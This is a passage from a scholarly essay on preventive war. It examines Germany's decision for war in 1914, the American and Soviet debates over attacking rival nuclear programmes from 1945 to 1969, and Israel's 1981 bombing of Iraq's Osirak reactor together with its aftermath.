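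Moltke gave the clearest statement of the preventive motive in May 1914, when he told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany had to fight a preventive war while it "could still more or less pass the test" (translation from Mental Floss, an American magazine). He expected Russia to finish arming in two or three years. Jagow's account may be unreliable because he wrote it from memory, after a lost war for which many people blamed him. He also recalled turning Moltke down. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, likewise contrasts Moltke's advice with the attitude of the Kaiser and the political leadership.

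Earlier chiefs of the general staff had given advice much like Moltke's. His uncle asked Bismarck for a preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and Schlieffen asked for one in 1905, according to 1914-1918-Online. The civilian leaders refused each time. Since these earlier requests did not lead to war, Moltke's advice cannot explain the war in 1914 unless something had changed the chancellor's mind.

Bethmann's own views are harder to establish. His assistant Kurt Riezler's diary entry for 7 July 1914 records Bethmann describing Russia as a growing nightmare. But the July 1914 entries, unlike most of the diary, are on loose sheets, and the historian Bernd Sösemann has argued that Riezler may have rewritten them later. After leaving office, Bethmann reportedly told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that it had been a preventive war in a certain sense, because the generals had said that Germany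 could still avoid defeat now but not in two years. That report is second-hand, and Bethmann was shifting blame to the army. Both sources are doubtful, but they agree, so Bethmann probably shared the fear of a stronger Russia even if he did not agree with Moltke's remedy.

Russia was certainly rearming, but it was much less clear what it would do with its army. The historian Stephen Schuker points out that German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, and he thinks an ill-defined future danger is not enough to call the war preventive. Robert Jervis replies that the German fears do not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations. In the bargaining models, fear of the peace that a stronger Russia could dictate would be reason enough to attack. But Moltke assumed that war was coming and asked only when Germany should fight it, rather than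 weighing war against a worse peace. There was much less evidence for his assumption than for the Russian troop numbers.

### The pressure of the last days of July

Nothing obliged Germany to act in a particular week until Russia began military preparations in late July 1914. On 29 July, Moltke explained to Bethmann in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* how the war would spread. Austria-Hungary had mobilised eight army corps against Serbia, and Russia was preparing twelve. Austria-Hungary could not fight Serbia with a superior Russian force behind it, so it would have to mobilise the rest of its army. A clash with Russia would follow, Germany would have to mobilise to save its ally, and France would join Russia.

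Moltke also warned that the military situation was getting less favourable "by the day", because Russia and France were preparing while Germany was not. Each day Russia gained left Germany with less of the six weeks it had reserved for beating France. The plan also called for seizing the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising, before its defenders were ready. Moltke had kept this so secret that Bethmann apparently learned of it only at the end of July. But Bethmann already knew that Germany could not negotiate for long once Russia had mobilised. He had said a week earlier that Germany would then have to strike immediately "to have any chance of winning at all".

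This is the first-strike advantage from the theory of preemption, and it helps explain why Reiter counted the First World War among his three preemptive wars. But the war was only partly preemptive. On 29 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, had told the German ambassador that mobilisation did not mean war in Russia and that the army could stand under arms for weeks without crossing the border. He was defending a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone, and Berlin had no reason to take his word for it. Even so, German leaders could be sure that their war plan would soon stop working, but had much weaker grounds for thinking that Russia was about to attack. Their position resembled that of the declining state in the preventive model, except that the decline took days instead of years.

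Fear of a rearmed Russia by 1917 can explain why Germany was willing to risk a European war when it encouraged Austria-Hungary in early July, but not why it hurried at the end of the month. The mobilisation timetables explain the hurry, and they would have applied in any year in which Russia mobilised.

### Did Germany want the war?

Fischer argued that the German government decided in early July to use the assassination as an opportunity for a war against France and Russia. Copeland, applying his theory of decline, goes further and argues that German leaders preferred a continental war even to a successful local war against Serbia, because it might be their last chance to fight Russia before it became too strong. In his view, Germany made its late peace moves mostly to put the blame on Russia.

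On 18 July, Jagow wrote to the ambassador in London that Russia was not ready to fight but would be in a few years. Fischer read this as an argument for attacking at once. According to Trachtenberg, Jagow drew the opposite conclusion, that an unready Russia would want to avoid war and the Austrian campaign could therefore stay local. Trachtenberg also found no proof in Fischer's section on the first week of July that anyone had decided on a European war. Schuker thinks these criticisms are exaggerated and most of Fischer's readings are convincing.

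Jack Levy took a middle position in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990). He thought German leaders most wanted a local war and preferred a continental war to a diplomatic defeat, but did not want a world war that included Britain. In his account, each government chose the best option that its alliances, war plans and domestic politics allowed, and each choice reduced the options of the others. Zagare emphasizes miscalculation in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*. In his game-theoretic account, the war spread because Berlin and Vienna both wrongly believed that Russia would eventually stand aside.

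Even the leaders who miscalculated knew that war was dangerous. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, finds that decision-makers in all five great powers that went to war recognised the hazards. Moltke predicted in his July memorandum that a general war would wreck European civilisation for decades. Bethmann had told parliament in 1913 that a world war would make earlier wars look like a children's game.

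The preventive motive and the hope of a local war are more compatible than the dispute suggests. If Russia backed down, Austria-Hungary would crush Serbia and the Franco-Russian alliance might crack. If Russia fought, Germany would face it before 1917. A government that reasoned this way could risk the larger war without wanting it, which is how Fearon expected the preventive motive to operate in most crises. This account seems to fit the evidence better than a plan for war settled in advance. It also fits Bethmann's behaviour at the end of July, when he urged Vienna to stop its army in Belgrade only after Britain had warned that it might not stay neutral.

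Historians have moved away from blaming Germany alone. Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, describe this change as the erosion of the "German paradigm". Trachtenberg argues that Russian and French leaders also thought in preventive terms. Copeland replies that these leaders mobilised because they expected war within days, which would make their motive preemptive and Germany's preventive. Schuker adds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power in either country.

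### Why several powers thought 1914 a good year

Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asked why every great power on the continent saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, which is a puzzle for bargaining theory. In a simple model of a power shift, they could not all see it that way. If Germany's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.35 by 1917, its enemies' chance rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so they should want to wait. They should even be willing to give way over Serbia to delay the war, as some German diplomats expected Russia to do.

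In *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (Good Authority, 2014), a summary for general readers, Snyder argues that France and Russia were both prepared to fight in 1914 and firmly committed to each other. Each feared that it might face Germany alone in a later crisis. If they gave way, Germany and Austria-Hungary could also disarm Serbia, win over other Balkan states and gain control of the Turkish Straits, which carried much of Russia's trade.

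Suppose, for illustration, that Russia has a 0.5 chance of winning in 1914 with France beside it. In 1917 its chance would be 0.65 with France but only 0.3 without. If Russia thinks France has a 0.5 chance of staying out in 1917, its average chance of winning then is 0.475, so it would rather fight in 1914. It would prefer to wait only if it thought the probability of French support was above about 0.57. Germany also prefers to fight in 1914 if it expects the alliance to hold.

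Germany and Russia could each reasonably think its odds were better in 1914 than in 1917, but only because they disagreed about how loyal France would be. Russia could hardly have corrected Germany's estimate by announcing that it doubted its ally, so private information may explain part of the puzzle. Snyder thinks rationalist explanations fall short here and gives weight to two other causes. All the continental armies planned to open with an attack, although each would have done better on the defensive, so they all overrated what they could gain by fighting soon. Domestic politics also affected how governments judged the timing, as threatened elites used nationalism to win over the middle classes.

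Snyder and Levy (2015) later debated the claim in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* It looks weakest for Russia. When the Russian ministers met on 24 July 1914, the influential agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, admitted that rearmament was incomplete. He argued for firmness anyway, because earlier concessions had not bought peace. He seems to have objected to backing down again, which does not mean he considered 1914 a good time to fight.

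### Three years before the feared date

Germany attacked in August 1914, about three years before Russia's Great Programme was due to finish. If the deadline that mattered was instead the last date on which the German war plan could work, Germany attacked much closer to it. Suppose Germany needed at least 30 days in the west before a major Russian attack, and the time Russia needed to mount one fell steadily from 40 days in 1914 to 18 in 1917. Russia would then need about 33 days in 1915 and 25 in 1916, so 1915 would be the last year in which the plan could work.

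The army also had reasons to favor war in 1914 in particular. Lambi, a historian of the German navy, describes the army's view that the change from two to three years of military service had weakened the French, that the Russians lacked confidence, and that German howitzers were better than either enemy's. And because the quarrel was about Serbia, Germany could count on Austria-Hungary to fight, which it could not do in a crisis over something else.

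This gives some support to an endgame model, in the version where the target becomes harder to attack before the rival's advantage is complete. The rest of the case fits less well. Russia's strength was growing each year, with no single jump at the end, and Krainin's analysis of long declines would put a war near the beginning. Russia was offering Germany nothing to make waiting worthwhile. An assassination that no German planned determined the month of the war, and without it Germany might have stayed at peace in 1914, as it had in 1912 and 1913. Historians also risk choosing the deadline to fit the war, since the end of the Great Programme, the opening of the Polish railways and the failure of the Schlieffen plan together offer an endgame for almost any year from 1913 to 1917.

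The deadline also depended on a war plan that failed even in 1914. Russian troops entered East Prussia in mid-August, well before German planners expected a serious attack. A small German army beat them at Tannenberg, but the main offensive in the west, which was meant to win the war quickly, failed on the Marne in September. Russia did collapse in 1917, the year its rearmament was due to be complete, and in March 1918 it signed a peace that gave up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces. By November Germany had lost the war, and the Kaiser had fled to the Netherlands.

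## Nuclear programmes the superpowers decided not to attack, 1945 to 1969

Germany in 1914 feared a Russian army that was growing every year. After 1945 the United States, and later the Soviet Union, faced rivals whose power would jump once they had nuclear weapons. This is much closer to the late step in the bargaining models. American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before 1954 and China in 1963–64, and Soviet officials argued for attacking China in 1969. Each time the stronger state held back, and the rival went on to build its arsenal.

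### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs, and American planners expected the Soviet Union to build them too. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war was widespread in early postwar planning, though its supporters were often cryptic about it because striking first went against an American ideal. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who expressed the reasoning behind preventive war. Russell's public position was milder than its reputation, because he wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and he expected it to accept.

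The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it probably could not have won quickly. It had parts for about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff then approved was based on the same assumption, according to the historian David Holloway. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

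The United States also did not know how long it had before the Soviet Union built a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A government that relied on this estimate and planned to strike at the last moment would have been years too late.

A single test did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal, so American officials now worried about a later date, when Soviet bombers could devastate the United States. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), traces this worry through to 1954 and finds that people near the top of the government took preventive war more seriously than historians had supposed.

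The policy paper NSC 68 set that date at 1954, when it expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote it between February and April 1950. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn. Even so, NSC 68 rejected preventive war. It argued that bombing alone would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that their army could still take most of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would ruin the allies the United States wanted to protect. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and winning would not settle the ideological conflict. Nitze's team proposed a large military build-up instead. They did accept preemption, and wanted American forces to strike first if those forces could see a Soviet attack coming.

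The argument became public in August 1950, when the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel peace. The administration disowned his speech. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week, and the air force chief relieved him. President Truman called preventive wars the "weapons of dictators", which Scott Silverstone, in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005), takes as evidence of a strong norm against them. Advocacy within the air force continued nonetheless. *Winged Defiance*, a study of its commanders' conferences and student essays, traces this advocacy up to 1954, when the State Department blocked a preventive strategy called Project Control.

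President Eisenhower rejected similar proposals. In 1953 a committee under General James Doolittle recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms and attacking if it refused. Eisenhower quickly turned this down, according to Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent*, a radio commentary that draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. A study group of the Joint Chiefs revived the idea in the spring of 1954, and the army chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that it went against the country's founding principles. In June Eisenhower asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government. He told reporters in August that preventive war was "an impossibility today" because it would leave cities in ruins. By the end of the year his formal national security policy ruled out preventive war.

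The military objection to attacking the Soviet Union changed over these years. In 1948 the United States had too few bombs to win quickly. By 1954 it had well over a thousand, but the Soviet Union could hit western Europe and probably some American cities. An attack may have looked more promising for a year or two in between, but the threat to Europe remained throughout.

There were moral objections throughout the period, but their influence is hard to measure because they never had to restrain a government that expected an easy war. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Political Limitations Air Power* (1950) called it unlikely that civilian leaders would ignore "that old fashioned American inhibition against initiating war". The navy was competing with the air force for money at the time, so this was not a neutral view. Eisenhower's doubts in 1953 about paying for deterrence indefinitely suggest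 that the inhibition was strong but not absolute. Hopes of an agreement mattered less. The American plan for international control of atomic energy had failed by the end of 1946, and containment rested on the belief that the United States could live with a nuclear rival for as long as necessary.

### The United States and China, 1963 to 1964

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. In early 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct what Kennedy's government considered doing about the programme.

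In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The list included sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But in his covering memo General Curtis LeMay called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". China might sign a treaty under pressure and break it later, and an American attack could easily lead to retaliation and a wider war. LeMay thought the odds would be much better with Soviet approval.

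In July 1963 Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a test ban and find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. According to Kennedy's arms control director, the president was willing to give up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked in return for Soviet cooperation. Khrushchev was not interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, because those who lacked such weapons shouted the loudest.

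Accounts differ on how far Kennedy meant to go. The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that he was pressing for a strike, and Bundy later described the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But the documents show that officials did more than talk. Days after Khrushchev's refusal, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid, and Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to such distant sites without being shot down. The Joint Chiefs finished their plan in December, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

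In October 1963 Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia "for the indefinite future". China would risk destruction by using its weapons first, because American forces could strike China but it could not strike the United States. He thought China wanted the weapons to deter an attack on its own territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his study's forecast that the United States would face much the same problems as before, including "relatively low-level border wars" and revolutionary movements. Johnson worried more about the political effects, since China's neighbours might become more accommodating towards it and India or Japan might want bombs of their own.

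In a second study, in April 1964, he considered the attack itself and thought it would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild, probably underground and behind better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The target list might also omit some important plants.

A delay of that length would prevent only part of the harm from a Chinese bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that the bomb would do the same harm every year after it was built, and that each year's harm counts 0.9 times as much as the previous year's. A five-year delay would then avert 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, of the total harm. If the attack had only a 50 per cent chance of hitting the plants that matter, it would avert about 20 per cent on average. The attack makes sense only if its drawbacks, including the risk of a war with China, are smaller than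 this expected benefit.

Johnson was right to worry about the target list. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb's uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that Johnson thought might never be finished. That plant had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964. On 26 August, a week after Chinese workers had assembled the device, the CIA estimated that the first test would come after the end of the year. On 15 October, the day before China tested the bomb, CIA scientists expected a test within six to eight months, though they conceded that it could happen at any time.

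President Lyndon Johnson had by then decided to let China's first nuclear test happen. On 15 September he accepted his advisers' recommendation against "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They kept open the possibility of attacking the plants if war broke out with China for another reason, and approached the Soviet government again. The Soviet ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. Bombing Baotou and Lanzhou in September would probably not have prevented the test, because the device was already assembled, but it could have slowed the production of more bombs.

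Burr and Richelson give most weight to President Johnson's aversion to war with China, which also limited what he would do in Vietnam. The State Department's analysis made a Chinese bomb seem tolerable, and the Soviet refusal made attacking alone more politically damaging. The election was weeks away, and Johnson was running as the peace candidate. Moral objections came up mostly as worries about world opinion. Kennedy might have decided differently, since he probably never saw Robert Johnson's first study and died before the second was complete.

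George Rathjens, of the US arms control agency, disputed Johnson's reassuring analysis in December 1964. He argued that the loss of two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, and that Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other countries' nuclear plans. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but Japan never built one. Johnson's forecast of China's own behaviour has held up much better than Kennedy's fears. China fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it did not use its bomb as cover for a general campaign of conquest.

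### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years after rejecting the American approaches, Soviet officials asked other governments about a Soviet attack on China's nuclear programme. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and had perhaps a few dozen weapons, but no missile that could reach Moscow. The Soviet Union therefore faced the longer shift that had worried Americans after 1949, in which a rival's small arsenal grows into one that could threaten the whole country. Soviet records on the crisis remain incomplete, so we do not know when Soviet leaders feared China would reach that point or how good their intelligence was.

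On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops attacked Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river. CNA, an American research organisation, judges that the Soviet Union probably started a second battle there two weeks later in retaliation. More clashes followed. Moscow repeatedly offered talks but hinted that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear sites. When the hints did not work, Soviet officials began asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). In August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react. The National Security Archive has published the American record of their conversation.

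President Nixon told his advisers that month that the United States could not let the Soviet Union smash China. The CIA director briefed journalists on the Soviet soundings, and on 5 September a senior State Department official gave a mild public warning that a major escalation would deeply concern Washington. History News Network's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian* reports a much stronger warning, in which the United States told Moscow that a strike would start a third world war. No known American document supports this account. The journalist Patrick Tyler has argued almost the opposite, that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike.

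News of the soundings convinced Chinese leaders that the threat was real. Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September. By October the leadership had left the capital, and China had put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. Border talks opened that month, but a final settlement took more than a decade.

Moscow may have meant the soundings to frighten China into those talks. In a passage quoted by a National Review correspondent, William Burr, who edited the American documents, leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both. If Moscow was trying to intimidate China, its hope of a deal explains both why it made threats and why it held back, and it got part of what it wanted without attacking.

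Soviet officials may still have seriously debated a strike. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat with very large nuclear weapons. In his account, Nikolai Ogarkov, another senior officer, warned that a limited strike would not be enough and that the Soviet Union could end up in an endless war against a huge population skilled in guerrilla fighting. Shevchenko was repeating what colleagues had told him, so the details are uncertain, but the military problem he described was real. China did not have a dependable second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. But Soviet planners could hardly be sure of destroying every bomb, and even if they did, they would still have been at war with the world's most populous country.

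There is little sign that moral objections mattered in Moscow. Schweller's finding that authoritarian leaders usually preferred preventive war does little to explain this case, because the authoritarian Soviet government chose not to attack even though it had a large military advantage.

### Why a coming shift in power was not enough

A model based only on the size of the expected shift in power would predict war in all three cases. The fuller bargaining models fit these cases better because they include the losses from fighting. A war across Europe or China would have destroyed so much that even a large shift in power might not have exceeded the bargaining surplus. Doubts about whether a strike would succeed, and about the war that might follow, appear in all three cases, so they are the best-supported explanation.

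The drawbacks of attacking only partly explain why the superpowers held back. The models also assume that a state which can no longer win a war will have to give up most of what it has, and Robert Johnson in effect rejected this assumption in his first study. In the earlier example, where the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3, fighting now is worth 4 and the best credible peace is worth 1.9. If the state instead expects to keep half the yearly benefit despite the fall, peace is worth 5 and it does not attack. Any yearly share above 0.4 would be enough. Nuclear weapons are good at deterring invasion but much less useful for taking things from other nuclear states, so a Chinese bomb would limit what the United States could do to China without letting China dictate terms to the United States.

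The timing of the debates fits the models fairly well. American planning became more serious as the Chinese test approached, which is the pattern Bas and Coe found more generally. But a state that waits until the last moment to attack has to know when that moment is, and American intelligence misjudged the first Soviet test by years and the first Chinese test by months. After each test, officials could also tell themselves that the decisive date would come later, when the rival had enough weapons and the means to deliver them.

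American officials repeatedly decided not to attack, but their stated reasons changed. In the 1940s they said they had too few bombs, in the 1950s that too many cities were vulnerable, and by 1964 that the threat was tolerable. Each argument was sound enough on its own, but the changes suggest that leaders were reluctant to start a major war and accepted whichever argument against it was strongest at the time.

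### Learning from wars that did not happen

These three cases are too few to show that a nuclear power will not attack another great power to stop a shift in power. If the chance of war had been 0.3 each time, the chance of no war in all three would still have been about a third (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Even at 0.5, it would have been one in eight. The cases were also not independent, since American leaders in 1964 had lived with a Soviet bomb for fifteen years.

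The conclusion also depends on the choice of cases. A list of nuclear programmes that states did attack, including Iraq's in 1981 and Iran's in 2025 and 2026, would suggest a very different rule. Those targets also differed, because neither Iraq nor Iran could have responded with a war on the scale that Eisenhower feared.

Decisions not to attack are also hard to judge in hindsight, because nobody can observe the war that a government avoided. VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006), from *Ethical Realism*, treats the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union as proof that containment was right and preventive war was wrong. The outcome supports that case, but the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Truman's restraint would look very different if that war had happened. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes the wider tension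 between historians, who stress uncertainty and context, and the policymakers and theorists who want lessons from them.

According to Silverstone, as summarised by Levy, Britain decided not to use force against Germany in 1936 because its leaders doubted that force would solve the problem and feared that it would leave an unstable and illegitimate postwar order. Eisenhower had much the same concern when he asked what to do with a ruined Soviet Union. Most people now think that the argument was wise in 1954 but a mistake in 1936, because Germany was much stronger when war came in 1939. The argument's merit therefore depended on facts about the rival that leaders could not be sure of at the time.

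### States that accepted decline

States have accepted greater losses of power than a rival's nuclear weapons would cause, without fighting a major war over them. Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power in the first half of the twentieth century. The British, French and Dutch gave up most of their empires after 1945. Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its allies in eastern Europe and then broke up, while it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. In *Destined for War* (2017) the political scientist Graham Allison counted sixteen cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, but the four exceptions include the British–American transition and the Cold War.

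These examples show that decline does not make war inevitable, but most of them differ from the case the preventive model describes. Bombing would not have revived the Soviet economy or stopped nationalist movements in the Soviet republics, whereas a government worried about a weapons programme can attack it if it is at a few known sites. The Soviet arsenal also protected Russia from invasion, so its leaders could give up a great deal without fearing for the survival of the state.

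Who gained from the decline mattered too. Britain gave way to a country whose help it needed against Germany, but it fought Germany in two world wars. The empires also did not end peacefully. France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Netherlands fought in Indonesia.

The Soviet case depended heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to use large-scale force. Other senior officials attempted a coup in August 1991 to hold the union together, and a more determined group might have fought for it. Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 suggest that its later leaders did not regard the loss as final.

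## Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor, and Iraq to 2003

On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor that French engineers were building at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. American and Soviet leaders had considered bombing a rival's nuclear plants before it had a weapon, but had not done it. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

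### The last weeks before the reactor started

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building nuclear weapons and required it to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear plants. But from about 1974 it tried to buy a French reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that France instead sold it a research reactor much less suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

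Before bombing the reactor, Israel tried and failed to persuade France and the United States to stop its construction. According to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Israeli agents bombed the reactor core in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer in April 1979, but only damaged it. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Iranian jets hit the reactor site at Tuwaitha in September 1980, in the first days of the Iran–Iraq war, but did little damage.

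Iraq had received its first shipment of highly enriched uranium fuel that July, and Israel expected the reactor to start running between July and September 1981. The Israeli government said that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad, which no Israeli government could do. Iraq was still years from a bomb, but Israel seemed to have only weeks left to attack. In the bargaining models, war comes earlier when a target is becoming harder to hit. The same thing happened here, although the deadline was set by what Israel was willing to do rather than by the reach of its aircraft. The deadline may also have been exaggerated. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed the claim about fallout.

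In October 1980 the Israeli cabinet voted ten to six to attack the reactor. Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister, opposed the attack, as did the heads of military intelligence and of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. They thought the danger was too distant to justify the risks, which included a quarrel with Washington and damage to the new peace with Egypt. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought an Iraqi bomb could mean another Holocaust. He postponed the raid in May 1981 after Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, urged him in a letter to drop it. France had just elected François Mitterrand, who seemed likely to be stricter about nuclear exports.

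Israel was due to vote on 30 June, and Begin reportedly feared that Peres would win and never order the attack. Begin's opponents accused him of bombing Iraq to win votes. Either motive would fit Powell's point that a government's own deadline can lead it to start a war sooner.

Eight F-16s flew over Jordan and Saudi Arabia and destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and all eight aircraft returned safely. On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The United States voted in favour but would not have accepted sanctions, and the resolution contained none.

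The raid was preventive by any usual standard, since Iraq had no bomb to use and the Israeli cabinet had deliberated for months. Israel claimed self-defence, however, and some of its supporters still call the raid preemptive. Farley observes in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the raid, condemned at first, gradually became respectable. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier.

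### Could Osirak have produced a bomb by 1991?

Cheney was thankful for the raid because he believed that without it Iraq would have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Whether Iraq would have had them depends first on how much plutonium the reactor could make, and the estimates Reiter collects differ by a factor of eight. The table also shows how long each rate would take to yield 5 kg, enough for a very sophisticated bomb that Iraq may not have been able to build.

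| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

The Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these, and thought Iraq would most likely need ten to thirty years to get enough plutonium for one warhead. Even by the Israeli estimate, Iraq could have had enough for a bomb before 1991 only if nobody stopped it.

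Iraq would have found it very hard to hide plutonium production at the reactor. French technicians were always on site and reported daily. To get enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would also have used much more fuel than research required, and France controlled the supply. France also wanted to switch to Caramel, a fuel with about 7 per cent of its uranium in the form that bombs need, compared with 93 per cent in the first shipment.

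Sceptics of inspection had some evidence for their doubts. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for several months after the Iranian raid, on the pretext that the site was unsafe, and a wartime blackout could have stopped the cameras from monitoring it. The French technicians' right to be there was also due to end in 1989. Reiter answers that some of them stayed throughout the 1980 episode and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. He seems right that Iraq could not have made plutonium there in secret for years.

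His argument is weaker on the uranium fuel. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to build a bomb from the reactor fuel it already had, including the 12 kg of highly enriched uranium that France had sent in 1980. A working reactor would have needed more deliveries, which would also have been highly enriched if France had not insisted on Caramel. But the crash effort had not succeeded when the war began in January 1991. Iraqi scientists had yet to solve several bomb design problems that they would have faced whatever material they used. So Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

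### How Iraq reacted to the raid

Saddam had detained Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, since 1979. In September 1981 Saddam brought him back to work on the nuclear programme and eventually to run it. Jafar recalls Saddam telling him that Iraq needed a deterrent to hold off Israeli aggression, and that the goal was now to build a bomb in secret. At Jafar's urging, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the secret work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet security service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants.

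Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". In a 2010 article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2011), she wrote that Iraq had no organisation, staff or money set aside for getting a bomb before June 1981, but had all of them three months later. She also argues in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq never meant to make plutonium for a bomb at Osirak and wanted the know-how for use if it later obtained a better reactor that nobody inspected.

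According to Reiter, the whole nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it, or about 17 times the staff and 25 times the money. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold increase in both. The larger figures come from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, and Hamza is a doubtful witness. Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar, and a former weapons inspector who had written with him came to think he exaggerated. The fact that the programme grew is much better established than the amount. The bigger budget also doesn't mean proportionate progress, because part of it paid for a more expensive way of getting bomb material.

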